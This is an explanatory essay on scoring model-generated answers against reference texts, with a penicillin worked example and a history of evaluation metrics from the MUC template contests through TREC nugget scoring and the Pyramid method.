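# Separating error counting from completeness checking when grading generated answers against a reference text

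## How an answer is compared with a reference text

One standard way to grade a language model's answer is to compare it with a reference text that the grader trusts, such as an expert's answer or an encyclopaedia article. The grader may be a person or another program. The answer can contain statements that are wrong or that no evidence supports, which a score called precision measures. It can also leave out things that the reference contains, which a score called recall measures.

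Two people can state the same fact in almost entirely different words, so a grader learns little from comparing texts word by word. Graders instead break both texts into short statements. A claim is a short statement from the answer that can be checked by itself. A reference item is a fact from the reference, which the answer may or may not cover. "Fleming, a Scot, discovered penicillin" contains two claims, since he could have discovered it without being a Scot. However, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that a flat list of yes-or-no checks cannot express order or grouping. For example, a recipe with its steps shuffled could pass every check.

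The next step is to match statements by meaning, which researchers do in several ways. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for testing systems that look up documents before they answer, uses a language model to decide whether one text entails a statement from the other, and runs the test in both directions. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for answering questions about scholarly papers, turns each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts a match when the similarity of two lists exceeds 0.9. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses a judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. The judge takes each reference fact as true and decides only whether a careful reader of the answer, with no other knowledge, would be confident of that fact, so an answer that is merely compatible with the fact does not cover it.

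### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model how penicillin became a medicine. The facts below are real, and the two texts are invented. The reference reads:

> Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. He was working at St Mary's Hospital in London, and a mould had contaminated one of his dishes of bacteria. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls. A team in Oxford later turned it into a usable drug. Fleming shared a Nobel Prize in 1945. Some people are allergic to penicillin.

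The model's answer reads:

> Alexander Fleming, a Scot, discovered penicillin in 1938 at St Mary's Hospital in London. He came back from a holiday to find that a mould had got into one of his dishes of bacteria. The mould was a species of Penicillium. Penicillin works by stopping bacteria from building cell walls. Fleming shared a Nobel Prize in 1945 and died in 1949.

The reference splits into eight items:

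1. Fleming discovered penicillin.
2. The discovery came in 1928.
3. Fleming was working at St Mary's Hospital in London.
4. A mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria.
5. Penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls.
6. A team in Oxford turned penicillin into a usable drug.
7. Fleming shared a Nobel Prize in 1945.
8. Some people are allergic to penicillin.

The answer makes ten claims:

| Claim in the answer | Match in the reference | True? |
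|---|---|---|
| 1. Fleming discovered penicillin. | item 1 | yes |
| 2. Fleming was a Scot. | none | yes |
| 3. The discovery came in 1938. | none (conflicts with item 2) | no |
| 4. Fleming was at St Mary's Hospital in London. | item 3 | yes |
| 5. He had just come back from a holiday. | none | yes |
| 6. A mould had got into a dish of bacteria. | item 4 | yes |
| 7. The mould was a species of Penicillium. | none | yes |
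| 8. Penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls. | item 5 | yes |
| 9. Fleming shared a Nobel Prize in 1945. | item 7 | yes |
| 10. Fleming died in 1949. | none | no |

Five claims in the answer have no match in the reference text: that Fleming was a Scot, the date 1938, the holiday, the species of mould and the death in 1949. Three reference items have no match in the answer: the date 1928, the Oxford team and the allergies. Each of these lists is a set difference, meaning the entries in one list that have no match in the other. Mathematicians use the term for sets whose members are either identical or not. Here somebody has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the accuracy of each list depends on the matching.

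Of the five leftover claims, only two are errors, since the discovery came in 1928 and Fleming died in 1955. The other three are true but missing from the reference.

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct or supported. Recall is the share of reference items that the answer covers.

precision = correct or supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = reference items covered ÷ all reference items

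Suppose an answer makes ten claims, five of which match items in a reference text that contains eight. A grader who counts every claim missing from the reference as an error gets a precision of 5/10, or 50%. A grader who looks up the other five claims and credits the three that are true gets 8/10, or 80%. Recall is 5/8, or 62.5%, in both cases, because a true extra claim does not cover any reference item.

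The numerators of 5/10 and 5/8 are equal only by coincidence in this example. One claim can cover several reference items, and several claims can repeat one item. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) notes this for software that pulls clauses out of contracts. If the penicillin answer had named Fleming as the discoverer twice, and the grader had kept both statements, six of its eleven claims would match the reference, but the answer would still cover five of the eight reference items.

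The date error adds an entry to both leftover lists, because the claim "1938" has no match in the reference and the item "1928" has no match in the answer. This single error therefore lowers both scores. A grader who adds the lists together counts eight differences when there are seven. A grader who treats every leftover reference item as an omission counts three omissions, when the answer omitted only the Oxford team and the allergies.

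Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterVLG*, score captions for photographs of disasters in much this way. A language model compares each claim in a caption with the facts of a reference caption and labels it matched, contradicted or not in the reference. A separate judge then decides which of the extra claims the photograph supports. Their strict precision would give the penicillin answer 5/10, and their version that checks the extra claims would give it 8/10. They also define a lenient version, which ignores extra claims and divides the matches by the matches plus the contradictions. It would give the answer 5/6, or 83%, which is the highest of the three figures only because the false date of death no longer counts. Recall is the same under all three.

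### Absent from the reference, or wrong

A claim is unsupported if the evidence consulted does not back it, whether or not the claim is true, and contradicted if it conflicts with that evidence. Both labels therefore depend on which evidence the grader consults. Against the reference alone, the claims about Fleming's holiday and his death in 1949 are both unsupported. A good biography would support the claim about the holiday and contradict the date of death. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate label, "neutral", for claims that the reference is insufficient to settle.

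Such unsettled claims are common. Jafari and colleagues classified the claims six models made on three question sets as supported, contradicted or not supported by the retrieved documents. The "not supported" group was the largest for every model and every question set. How a grader treats these claims can therefore affect the score more than the contradicted claims do.

When a reference is complete, a claim's absence from it is good evidence that the claim is wrong. If a railway timetable lists no 10:15 train, there is no 10:15 train. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. Ru and colleagues apply it to long answers by stipulating that each reference answer is "complete and correct" and counting every claim it does not entail as incorrect. A paragraph about penicillin is less likely to be complete than a timetable, so this method can count correct claims as errors. The *PaperTrail*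 researchers expected their precision figures to be too low for this reason, because their reference lists were less finely divided than the claims they extracted.

Some graders deliberately mark down extra material even when it is true. *PolyReal* (2026), a test of models on polymer science, instructs its judge to count false statements, correct but irrelevant statements, and repetitions all as faults. The resulting precision score is a reasonable measure of padding but an unclear measure of error, since a precision of 50% could mean that half the answer is false or that half of it is irrelevant or repeated.

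A match does not establish that an answer is true either. If a typist had put 1938 into the reference, the answer's wrong date would have counted as correct. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026), which compares machine and manual transcription of a printed directory, gives a formula for how often the two agree when both can be wrong. If the machine is wrong with probability *e*ₘ and the reference with probability *e*ᵣ, and their errors are independent and never produce the same wrong value, they agree with probability (1 − *e*ₘ)(1 − *e*ᵣ). With errors of 5% on each side, agreement is about 90%, and treating that figure as the machine's accuracy would nearly double its error rate. Errors that the machine and the reference share inflate the agreement instead.

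In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) found that claims unsupported by the reference were often true. They gave 230 financial requests to 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it. As the reference, they used the record of what the system had retrieved or calculated. They checked each claim against that record and consulted outside sources where it was insufficient or conflicting. If they had counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flags would have been false alarms, because the further check confirmed the claims.

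### Two lists, two kinds of work

A grader has to check the leftover claims against outside sources. Whether Fleming died in 1949, for example, is a factual question, so the grader needs a source that covers it. The result doesn't depend on what the user wanted to know.

The grader already takes the leftover reference items as true, so it has no facts to look up for them. It has to decide whether each one belonged in an answer to this question. An omission is a reference item that the answer should have covered but did not. The user asked how penicillin became a medicine, and it became one through the Oxford team's work, so leaving out the team is an omission, while leaving out the allergies is not. This is a judgment, and two sensible graders could disagree about whether the answer should have mentioned the Nobel Prize.

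Jafari and colleagues leave this decision to a judge, which rates every reference fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for salience, where a 5 means that leaving the fact out would seriously harm the answer. The ratings can then serve as weights, so that missing a central fact lowers the score more than missing a minor one. The judge rates the facts without seeing the answer, and that order is worth keeping. If a grader removed the allergies from the list only after noticing that the answer had missed them, recall would rise from 5/8 to 5/7, while the Nobel Prize, which is hardly more relevant, would stay on the list and still count toward recall.

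A single overall grade doesn't show whether an answer contains errors or omits content. The usual grade, the F-measure, is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall. With equal weights, an answer with 80% precision and 50% recall gets the same score as one with 50% precision and 80% recall, though the first needs more content and the second needs its facts checked.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how each score responds when an answer fails in only one way. They had the model GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two damaged copies of every answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. These were the average scores on the open-ended questions:

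| Version of the answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.62% | 24.35% |
| Key information removed | 83.58% | 18.61% |
| Key information falsified | 78.84% | 23.23% |

Removing the key information left precision unchanged, so a grader using precision alone would have missed the omission. Falsifying it lowered precision by about five points and barely changed recall. The removals took out more than the design intended. The shortened answers averaged about 20 claims, against 29 in the originals, so the drop in recall reflects more than one lost fact. Even so, neither score fell far, because the key information is only one statement among dozens in a long answer. For example, a model asked how many planets the solar system has can name all of them without giving the number, or it can give the number as nine.

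An overall grade can also rank systems in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues first scored 18 systems on checklists of what a good response to each request should do, without auditing the individual claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, came first. When the researchers audited the claims and deducted points for factual errors, it lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex CLI, lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. About 42% of the DeepSeek system's responses contained at least one claim that had no support in its record and that outside evidence refuted, compared with 3% for the GPT system. When financial experts compared pairs of answers that the two scoring methods had ranked in opposite orders, they agreed with the audited score on 66.1% of the pairs and with the checklist score on 19.9%.

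## Scoring filled-in templates in the 1990s

Precision and recall began as measures of document search. A search had high precision if most of the documents it returned were relevant, and high recall if it returned most of the relevant documents. In the early 1990s the organisers of the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) adapted both measures to individual facts. MUC was a series of contests in which research groups built programs that read short reports and copied the important facts into a form.

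The first contests had no common scoring method. Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993) recount in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* that six groups demonstrated programs in 1987 without any scores, and that in 1989 eight groups marked their own output by hand and applied the guidelines differently. For MUC-3, in 1991, the organisers wrote an answer key and a scoring program. Fifteen systems read 100 unseen messages, many of them news reports about terrorism in Latin America. For each attack, a system had to fill in a template, a form with 18 slots for facts such as the date, the target and the injuries.

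One message reports attacks on a bank, a police station and a fast-food restaurant in Medellín, Colombia, in September 1989. The answer key has templates only for the bank and the restaurant, because the rules excluded attacks on the police. A template for the police station would have counted as an error, although the attack happened.

### The tallies and the four measures

The scoring program compared each slot in a system's template with the same slot in the key, and asked a person to decide when the two did not match. Each comparison added one to a tally. These examples use the key for the restaurant bombing, with invented responses:

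| Tally | When it applies | Key | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | the two are equivalent | target: fast-food restaurant | restaurant |
| Partial | the two nearly match | place: Medellín, Colombia | Colombia |
| Incorrect | the two do not match | type: bombing | kidnapping |
| Spurious | only the response has a fill | organisation responsible: blank | a guerrilla group |
| Missing | only the key has a fill | effect on people: policeman injured | blank |

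The possible fills are the correct, partial, incorrect and missing ones added together, which is everything the key asked for. The actual fills are the correct, partial, incorrect and spurious ones, which is everything the system wrote. The measures are then:

recall = (correct + ½ partial) ÷ possible

precision = (correct + ½ partial) ÷ actual

overgeneration = spurious ÷ actual

undergeneration = missing ÷ possible

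An incorrect fill counts toward both the possible and the actual fills, so it lowers both recall and precision, as the wrong date did in the penicillin answer. Chinchor and colleagues describe it as two errors, a spurious answer and a failure to give the right one.

A slot left blank in both the answer key and the response did not affect the score. In *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor and Sundheim defend this rule on the grounds that crediting blanks as correct would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems on one MUC-4 test set. Immature systems that left most slots empty would have moved the most.

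The organisers also measured how well people did. Two evaluators agreed on which attacks in the MUC-3 test needed a template and then filled in the templates separately. One settled the official key, and the other's version scored 87% recall and 91% precision against it. This is a generous estimate of human agreement, because the two had already discussed the hardest question, which attacks to include. They still differed widely on the names of individual attackers. The second evaluator entered 61 names and got 59 right but left out 43 that were in the key, for a precision of 97% and a recall of 57%. The best systems reached 40–50% recall and 55–65% precision overall, and every system had higher precision than recall.

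### Spurious output and the F-measure

Chinchor, in *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, explains that the organisers introduced the overgeneration measure to deter groups from chasing higher scores by writing too much. The official MUC-3 score weakened this deterrent by counting the whole template for an invented attack as a single spurious fill, whereas it counted every slot in the template for an overlooked attack as missing. The second evaluator's version, for example, contained one extra template, which added one spurious fill under the official rule. A stricter rule that also counted the template's contents raised the spurious total from 65 to 83.

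The program also paired each response template with whichever key template gave the best score, however little the two had in common. A system could therefore earn credit for describing a different attack. In *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*, Sundheim concluded that the MUC-3 measures had encouraged groups to raise recall even when this caused heavy overgeneration. For MUC-4, in 1992, the organisers adopted a stricter official rule that let the program pair two templates only if they shared a minimum amount of content.

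They also wanted to rank the systems. At MUC-3, Sundheim writes, there had been no scientific grounds for placing a system with 50% recall and 50% precision above one with 30% and 70%. The organisers therefore adopted the F-measure:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. They count equally at β = 1, while recall counts twice as much at β = 2 and half as much at β = 0.5. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of two numbers than an ordinary average is, so at equal weights the 50/50 system gets 50% and the 30/70 system gets 42%. The organisers wanted the balanced system to rank higher because they hoped this would push developers to improve both scores.

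Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the formula to a 1979 textbook on document search by C. J. van Rijsbergen. He called his measure E, which equals 1 − F, and the MUC organisers used the letter F because they confused E with another function in the book. He justified the harmonic mean by arguing that users become less willing to give up precision as they gain recall. Christen and colleagues find this justification weak and report that many later researchers gave no reason for using F or used it because others in their field did.

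### Three systems with the same error rate

By MUC-5, in 1993, F had become the number that everyone looked at, and the organisers thought it was displacing precision and recall. They also had a complaint about precision and recall themselves. A system can leave out a fact, add one that does not belong, or put a wrong fact in the place of a right one, and the two scores do not show the last of these separately. The organisers therefore made a new measure official, the error per response fill:

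error = (incorrect + ½ partial + missing + spurious) ÷ (correct + partial + incorrect + missing + spurious)

Alongside it they reported undergeneration, overgeneration and a measure of wrong fills:

substitution = (incorrect + ½ partial) ÷ (correct + partial + incorrect)

Chinchor and Sundheim illustrate the need for the extra measures with three imaginary systems:

| | System A | System B | System C |
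|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Spurious | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Error per response fill | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Recall | 33% | 33% | 27% |
| Precision | 27% | 43% | 43% |
| F, equal weights | 29.7% | 37.3% | 33.2% |
| Undergeneration | 0% | 44% | 36% |
| Overgeneration | 18% | 29% | 0% |
| Substitution | 67% | 40% | 57% |

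Each system has 40 errors out of 55, with a partial match counting as half an error. Systems A and B also have the same recall, but for different reasons. System A wrote something in every slot filled in the key but often chose the wrong fill, while system B missed 20 facts. A developer would have to improve A's choice of fills and B's coverage.

Systems B and C have the same precision, but B wrote ten fills where the key had nothing, and C wrote no such fills. C's precision is low only because some of its fills were wrong or partly wrong, so low precision does not prove that a system adds material.

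B ranks first by F, C second and A third. If recall counts twice as much as precision, the scores become 31.9% for A, 34.9% for B and 29.4% for C, so A ranks above C. Which order is correct depends on how much the evaluator decides a missing fact matters compared with a wrong one.

The choice of main score mattered much less for the real MUC-5 systems. The error rate and the F-measure ranked them the same way, although four more pairs of systems had statistically significant differences in error rate than in F-measure. The separate measures were useful mainly for finding out what had gone wrong in each system.

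### How merging the scores changes the weight of an error

In *Performance Measures for Information Extraction*, Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000) accept precision and recall as separate measures and object only to combining them. They use speech recognition terms, in which a substitution is a wrong item in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing item and an insertion is a spurious item. Let *C* be the number of correct fills, and *S*, *D* and *I* the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions. With no partial credit, the reference has *N* = *C* + *S* + *D* fills and the response has *M* = *C* + *S* + *I*.

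Precision is *C*/*M* and recall is *C*/*N*. With equal weights, their harmonic mean is:

F = 2*C* ÷ (*M* + *N*)

Since *M* + *N* = 2*C* + 2*S* + *D* + *I*, dividing the top and bottom by two gives:

F = *C* ÷ (*C* + *S* + ½(*D* + *I*))

The shortfall from a perfect score is therefore:

1 − F = (*S* + ½(*D* + *I*)) ÷ (*C* + *S* + ½(*D* + *I*))

Each substitution counts in full in the numerator, while each deletion or insertion counts as a half. Changing β does not remove this discount, because the weights on deletions and insertions always add up to one. With β = 2, for example, a deletion counts as 0.8 of an error and an insertion as 0.2.

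Whether this is a flaw depends on how much a substitution should count. Doubling the numerator and denominator of the last formula gives (2*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ (*M* + *N*), in which each deletion or insertion counts once and each substitution counts twice. That agrees with the MUC-3 view of an incorrect fill as two errors. Makhoul and colleagues instead consider the work needed to correct the output. Replacing a wrong date takes one correction, so on their account a wrong date should count once, like a missing date.

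The MUC-5 error rate gives all three kinds of error the same weight in its numerator. Makhoul and colleagues call it a big step in the right direction and find it curious that MUC had not used it as a primary measure, although Chinchor and Sundheim had made it exactly that in 1993. Their remaining objection concerns its denominator, *N* + *I*, which grows with every insertion and so softens the effect of adding more. They propose dividing by the size of the reference alone, and call the result the slot error rate:

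slot error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

To show the difference, they compare a system that produces nothing with one that misses every fact in the reference and adds 0.2*N* spurious fills:

| Output | Deletions | Insertions | MUC-5 error rate | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | *N* | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only spurious fills | *N* | 0.2*N* | 1.0 | 1.2 |

F is zero in both cases, so it does not separate them either. The slot error rate does separate them, but it can exceed 100%. Makhoul and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a user of the second system gets no useful information and also has to deal with wrong information.

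They then calculated the measures for the best system in each of three tests at MUC-6. The systems had to find and label names in the Named Entity test, describe people and organisations in the Template Element test, and describe events in the Scenario Template test. All figures are percentages:

| Test | F | 1 − F | MUC-5 error rate | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Entity | 96.42 | 3.58 | 5.01 | 5.07 |
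| Template Element | 79.99 | 20.01 | 29.46 | 30.80 |
| Scenario Template | 56.40 | 43.60 | 56.52 | 61.17 |

In each test, 1 − F is roughly 30% lower than the slot error rate. Most of the gap comes from the halved weights, since in each test the MUC-5 error rate is much further from 1 − F than from the slot error rate. The 30% figure comes from three results and varies with the mix of errors. For a system that made only substitutions, 1 − F and the slot error rate would be identical.

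### The slot error rate of the penicillin answer

Of the eight reference items for the penicillin answer, the date of the discovery counts as a substitution, and the Oxford team and the allergies count as deletions. The answer also makes four extra claims, and only one of them, the date of Fleming's death, is false.

The slot error rate is (1 + 2 + 4)/8, or 87.5%, if all four extra claims count as insertions, and (1 + 2 + 1)/8, or 50%, if only the false one does. The three true claims account for the 37.5-point difference. If every extra claim counts, two more true facts about Fleming would raise the rate to 112.5%, which is worse than the 100% for a blank page.

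By comparison, 1 − F under the stricter rule is 8/18, or 44%. The F-measure is less sensitive to extra claims, but it still falls with each true addition. Changing the denominator does not fix this problem, which comes from counting true claims as insertions.

### A closed answer key

The MUC organisers could fairly count every extra fill as spurious, because the slots determined which kinds of fact belonged in a template and written rules determined which attacks to include. Scorers did not have to decide whether an extra fill was true or whether a reader would have wanted a missing one.

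The organisers wrote many doubtful cases into the key in advance. It listed alternative wordings, such as "restaurant" for "fast-food restaurant", and marked some fills as optional, so a system lost nothing by leaving them out. The size of the reference was therefore not quite fixed. Chinchor and Sundheim give an invented case in which the key requires at least 30 fills and allows up to 60, so 40 errors give an error rate between 0.67 and 1.33 relative to the key. In a sample score report from MUC-5 the range was only 0.88 to 0.90, so the ambiguity could be small in practice.

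Matching was also fairly dependable. *Four Scorers and Seven Years Ago*, by Chinchor and Dungca, describes the MUC-6 method, which first paired each item in the response with an item in the key and then scored the pairs. Most fills were short phrases or choices from a fixed list, so there was limited room for dispute. At MUC-4 the participants scored their own systems, and the organisers then rescored them. Sundheim reports that overall recall and precision changed by at most two percentage points on one test set and four on the other. The changes were partly due to corrections the organisers had made to the key and the scoring program between the two scorings.

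## Counting key facts in definitions and summaries, 2002 to 2007

Nobody can write a closed answer key like MUC's for a question such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", because a good answer might run to a paragraph, use any wording, and leave out much that is true of him. In the early 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted to score such answers. NIST runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of tests for search and question-answering systems. TREC's earlier question-answering tests had used short factual questions, whose answers an assessor could mark right or wrong.

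### The definitions pilot

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) reports on a pilot test of a scoring method. NIST's assessors searched news articles for people and things to define. They wrote 25 questions beginning "Who is" or "What is", and their own definition of a paragraph or two for each. Six research groups submitted eight runs, each containing one system's answers to all the questions. Each answer was a list of text fragments, with the most important supposed to come first. Answers could be any length, but the groups knew that irrelevant material would lower their scores.

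Two assessors, one of whom had written the question, first gave each answer separate marks out of ten for content and organisation. A high content mark meant that the answer included most of the information it should and little that was misleading. The question writers' marks and the other assessors' marks both put system F first, system A second, and C and H in the last two places, but they ordered the four systems in between differently. Voorhees attributes the differences largely to assessors interpreting the organisation mark in different ways. She used the rankings they agreed on as a rough standard that a more exact score should reproduce.

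Each assessor then drew up a list of nuggets for the question, using all the systems' answers and the author's definition. A nugget is a fact that an assessor can judge to be either present in an answer or absent from it. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good definition had to include them. The assessor then searched every answer for every nugget. A nugget repeated within an answer counted only once.

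These judgements were enough to calculate recall. Precision also required the total number of facts in an answer, which assessors had found unworkably difficult to count in a trial before the pilot. One fragment about Reeve mentions that he "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of" *Rear Window*. That might be one fact, that Reeve is in a television film, or four: he has a leading role, the film is a remake, ABC is showing it, and it is on Sunday. An assessor counting every fact in the answer has to make this choice for each fragment, which is unnecessary when looking only for six listed nuggets.

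### Length as a stand-in for precision

Recall alone would not do, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire collection of documents. Voorhees therefore borrowed an idea from the evaluation of summaries and used length as a rough substitute for precision, on the assumption that people prefer the shorter of two definitions with the same content. The calculation has four steps:

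1. Count the nuggets in the answer, vital or not, and allow 100 characters for each, ignoring spaces.
2. If the answer is no longer than its allowance, precision is 1. Otherwise it is 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length, which simplifies to allowance ÷ length.
3. Divide the number of vital nuggets in the answer by the number of vital nuggets on the list to get recall.
4. Combine the two in the F-measure with β = 5, which treats recall as five times as important as precision.

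Voorhees calls the value of 5 arbitrary, though it reflected the emphasis on content in the first round of marking and the fact that length is a crude measure of precision.

She intended non-vital nuggets not to affect the score, but they can raise it when an answer is over its length allowance. Suppose a 600-character answer has an allowance of 300 characters, for a precision of 0.5. Adding a non-vital nugget in 40 characters raises its allowance to 400 and its precision to 400/640, or 0.625.

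The list for Reeve had three vital nuggets: that he was an actor, his accident, and his treatment or therapy. The three others were his activism on spinal cord injury, his autobiography and his activism on human embryo research. One system's answer contained two of the vital nuggets and one of the others, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. The answer had only about 170 characters, which gives it a precision of 1. The table shows what would happen if the same three nuggets came in a longer answer:

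| Length in characters | Precision | F, β = 5 | F, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (actual) | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 600 (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 3,000 (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

With β = 5, an answer ten times as long as its allowance loses only about a fifth of its score. If the 3,000 characters also mentioned Reeve's treatment, recall would rise to 1, the allowance to 400 characters and F to 0.80, well above the short answer's 0.68. A system that could not tell which facts mattered therefore scored higher by printing everything it had.

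Length measures verbosity and cannot distinguish a false sentence from a true one. The real answer about Reeve was 130 characters under its allowance, so adding either "He was born in 1952", which is true, or "He was born in 1962", which is false, would have left its score unchanged. In an answer already over its allowance, the two sentences would have lowered the score equally. The content mark in the first round had at least taken misleading information into account.

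These were the results for the eight systems:

| System | Average length in characters | F, question authors | F, other assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 936 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| A | 1,121 | 0.606 | 0.687 |
| D | 282 | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| G | 165 | 0.562 | 0.671 |
| E | 534 | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| B | 1,237 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| C | 85 | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| H | 34 | 0.330 | 0.365 |

The two sets of assessors ranked the systems identically, except that D and G, which had almost equal scores, swapped places. The rankings were also consistent with the first round, with F and A at the top and C and H at the bottom. Voorhees concludes that people agree well enough on the basic facts of a definition to make recall usable. This evidence is indirect, because systems can keep their order even when the lists used to score them differ.

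The choice of β changed the systems' rankings more than the choice of assessor did. As Voorhees gave precision more weight, the terse system G rose from fourth to first, while system F fell to second and then third. System B, which returned complete sentences and had the longest answers, fell from sixth to last.

### Long answers and missed nuggets at TREC 2003

NIST used the method for 50 definition questions at TREC 2003, and the results clearly showed that it rewarded long answers. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a simple baseline they submitted alongside their real system. It copied sentences that mentioned the person or thing in the question, skipped those that mostly repeated earlier words, and stopped once it had passed 4,000 characters. It scored 0.49, beating every other run except the three from their real system, the best of which scored 0.555. They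 suggest that the technology was still immature, or that the long answers had "fooled" a score with β = 5. They also calculated that their best run would have scored 0.614 with perfect precision and 0.797 with perfect recall.

In *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (2004), Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin compared that winning run with their own. Their answers averaged 620 characters and scored 0.309, while the winning answers averaged 2,059 characters. When precision and recall were weighted equally, the two systems scored almost the same, so the ranking and the apparent gap in quality depended on β. NIST lowered β to 3 the following year.

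Hildebrandt and colleagues had also submitted the same answers three times, which in effect tested the assessors' consistency. The three copies scored 0.309, 0.282 and 0.282. For the question "Who is Alger Hiss?", one copy received 0.671 and the other two received zero. The researchers found 48 nuggets clearly present in their answers that the assessors had not consistently recognised. Some variation averages out over many questions, but 50 questions were too few. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that two runs had to differ by 0.1 to give 95% confidence that the difference was real, and relatively few pairs did.

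The nugget lists also caused problems. For Bausch & Lomb, an eye care company, the assessor marked its presence in 50 countries as vital but not its headquarters in Rochester, New York. "English poet" was a single nugget for Alexander Pope, although an answer could give his nationality without his occupation. An assessor looking for "Harlem civil rights leader" rejected "New York civil rights activist" as a description of Al Sharpton.

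Some relevant facts were missing from the lists. The list for the skier Alberto Tomba, for example, left out the fact that he is Italian. An answer that mentioned his nationality got no extra allowance, so the scoring treated a true and useful statement as padding.

### Weighting facts by how many people include them

Evaluators of summaries faced a similar problem. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), another NIST series, compared each system's summary with a single human summary. For its 2003 contest, DUC had four human summaries of each set of news articles, any of which could serve as the reference. When evaluators scored the human summaries against one another, some received as little as 0.1, while some machine summaries received 0.5. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), proposed using this variation, since the facts that most people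 include when summarising the same articles are probably the important ones.

In the Pyramid method, an annotator reads several human summaries and groups the passages that express the same content. Each group is a content unit, which is similar to a nugget and never longer than a clause. Its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. For example, four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing all mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, and three of them dated the indictment to 1991, so the accusation has a weight of 4 and the date a weight of 3. Usually a few units have high weights and many have low ones, so arranging them in tiers by weight produces a pyramid.

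The annotator then looks for these units in a new summary and adds up their weights. Content that is not in the pyramid has a weight of zero. The score is:

pyramid score = total weight of the units in the summary ÷ highest total weight possible for *X* units

In the original version, *X* is the number of units in the new summary, including those with no weight. The annotator finds the highest possible total by adding the weights of the *X* heaviest units in the pyramid.

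Suppose four people summarise how penicillin became a medicine, and their summaries contain the eight items from the earlier reference with these weights:

| Weight | Content units |
|---|---|
| 4 | Fleming discovered penicillin; a team in Oxford turned it into a usable drug |
| 3 | The discovery came in 1928; a mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria |
| 2 | Fleming was working at St Mary's Hospital; he shared a Nobel Prize in 1945 |
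| 1 | Penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls; some people are allergic to it |

A new summary reads: "Fleming, a Scot, discovered penicillin at St Mary's Hospital after a mould had contaminated a dish of bacteria." It has four units, weighted 4 for the discovery, 2 for the hospital, 3 for the mould and 0 for Fleming's nationality, which add up to 9. The four heaviest units in the pyramid add up to 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, so the original score is 9/14, or 64%.

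Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, also define a modified score, in which *X* is the average number of units in the human summaries. The weights in the example add up to 20 over four summaries, so the average is five units. The five heaviest units add up to 16, which makes the modified score 9/16, or 56%. The two scores respond differently when the summary becomes shorter or longer:

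| New summary | Units | Total weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that Fleming discovered penicillin | 1 | 4 | 4/4 = 100% | 4/16 = 25% |
| The summary above | 4 | 9 | 9/14 = 64% | 9/16 = 56% |
| The same, plus two facts not in the pyramid | 6 | 9 | 9/18 = 50% | 9/16 = 56% |

The original score is closer to precision, since a summary with a single well-chosen fact gets full marks and padding lowers the score. Unlike ordinary precision, it also falls when a summary uses a light unit in place of a heavier one, such as mentioning the hospital instead of the Oxford team. The modified score is closer to recall, since it depends on how much of the important content the summary covers, and padding does not affect it.

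Neither version measures whether a summary's facts are true. If the summary called Fleming a Welshman, the false unit would have a weight of zero, just as the true one does, and both scores would stay the same.

### How far annotators agreed

Nenkova and Passonneau separately annotated the same four summaries about Philippine Airlines. Their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Scores based on the two annotations differed by 0.03 or less for three summaries and by 0.08 for the fourth.

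DUC 2005 was a harder test. Untrained annotators worked under time pressure, comparing 250-word summaries, most of them written by machines, with pyramids. In the sets that two people annotated, the pyramids had between 88 and 171 units, and alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. The resulting scores agreed better, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.95, partly because two annotators can find different units and still reach similar totals.

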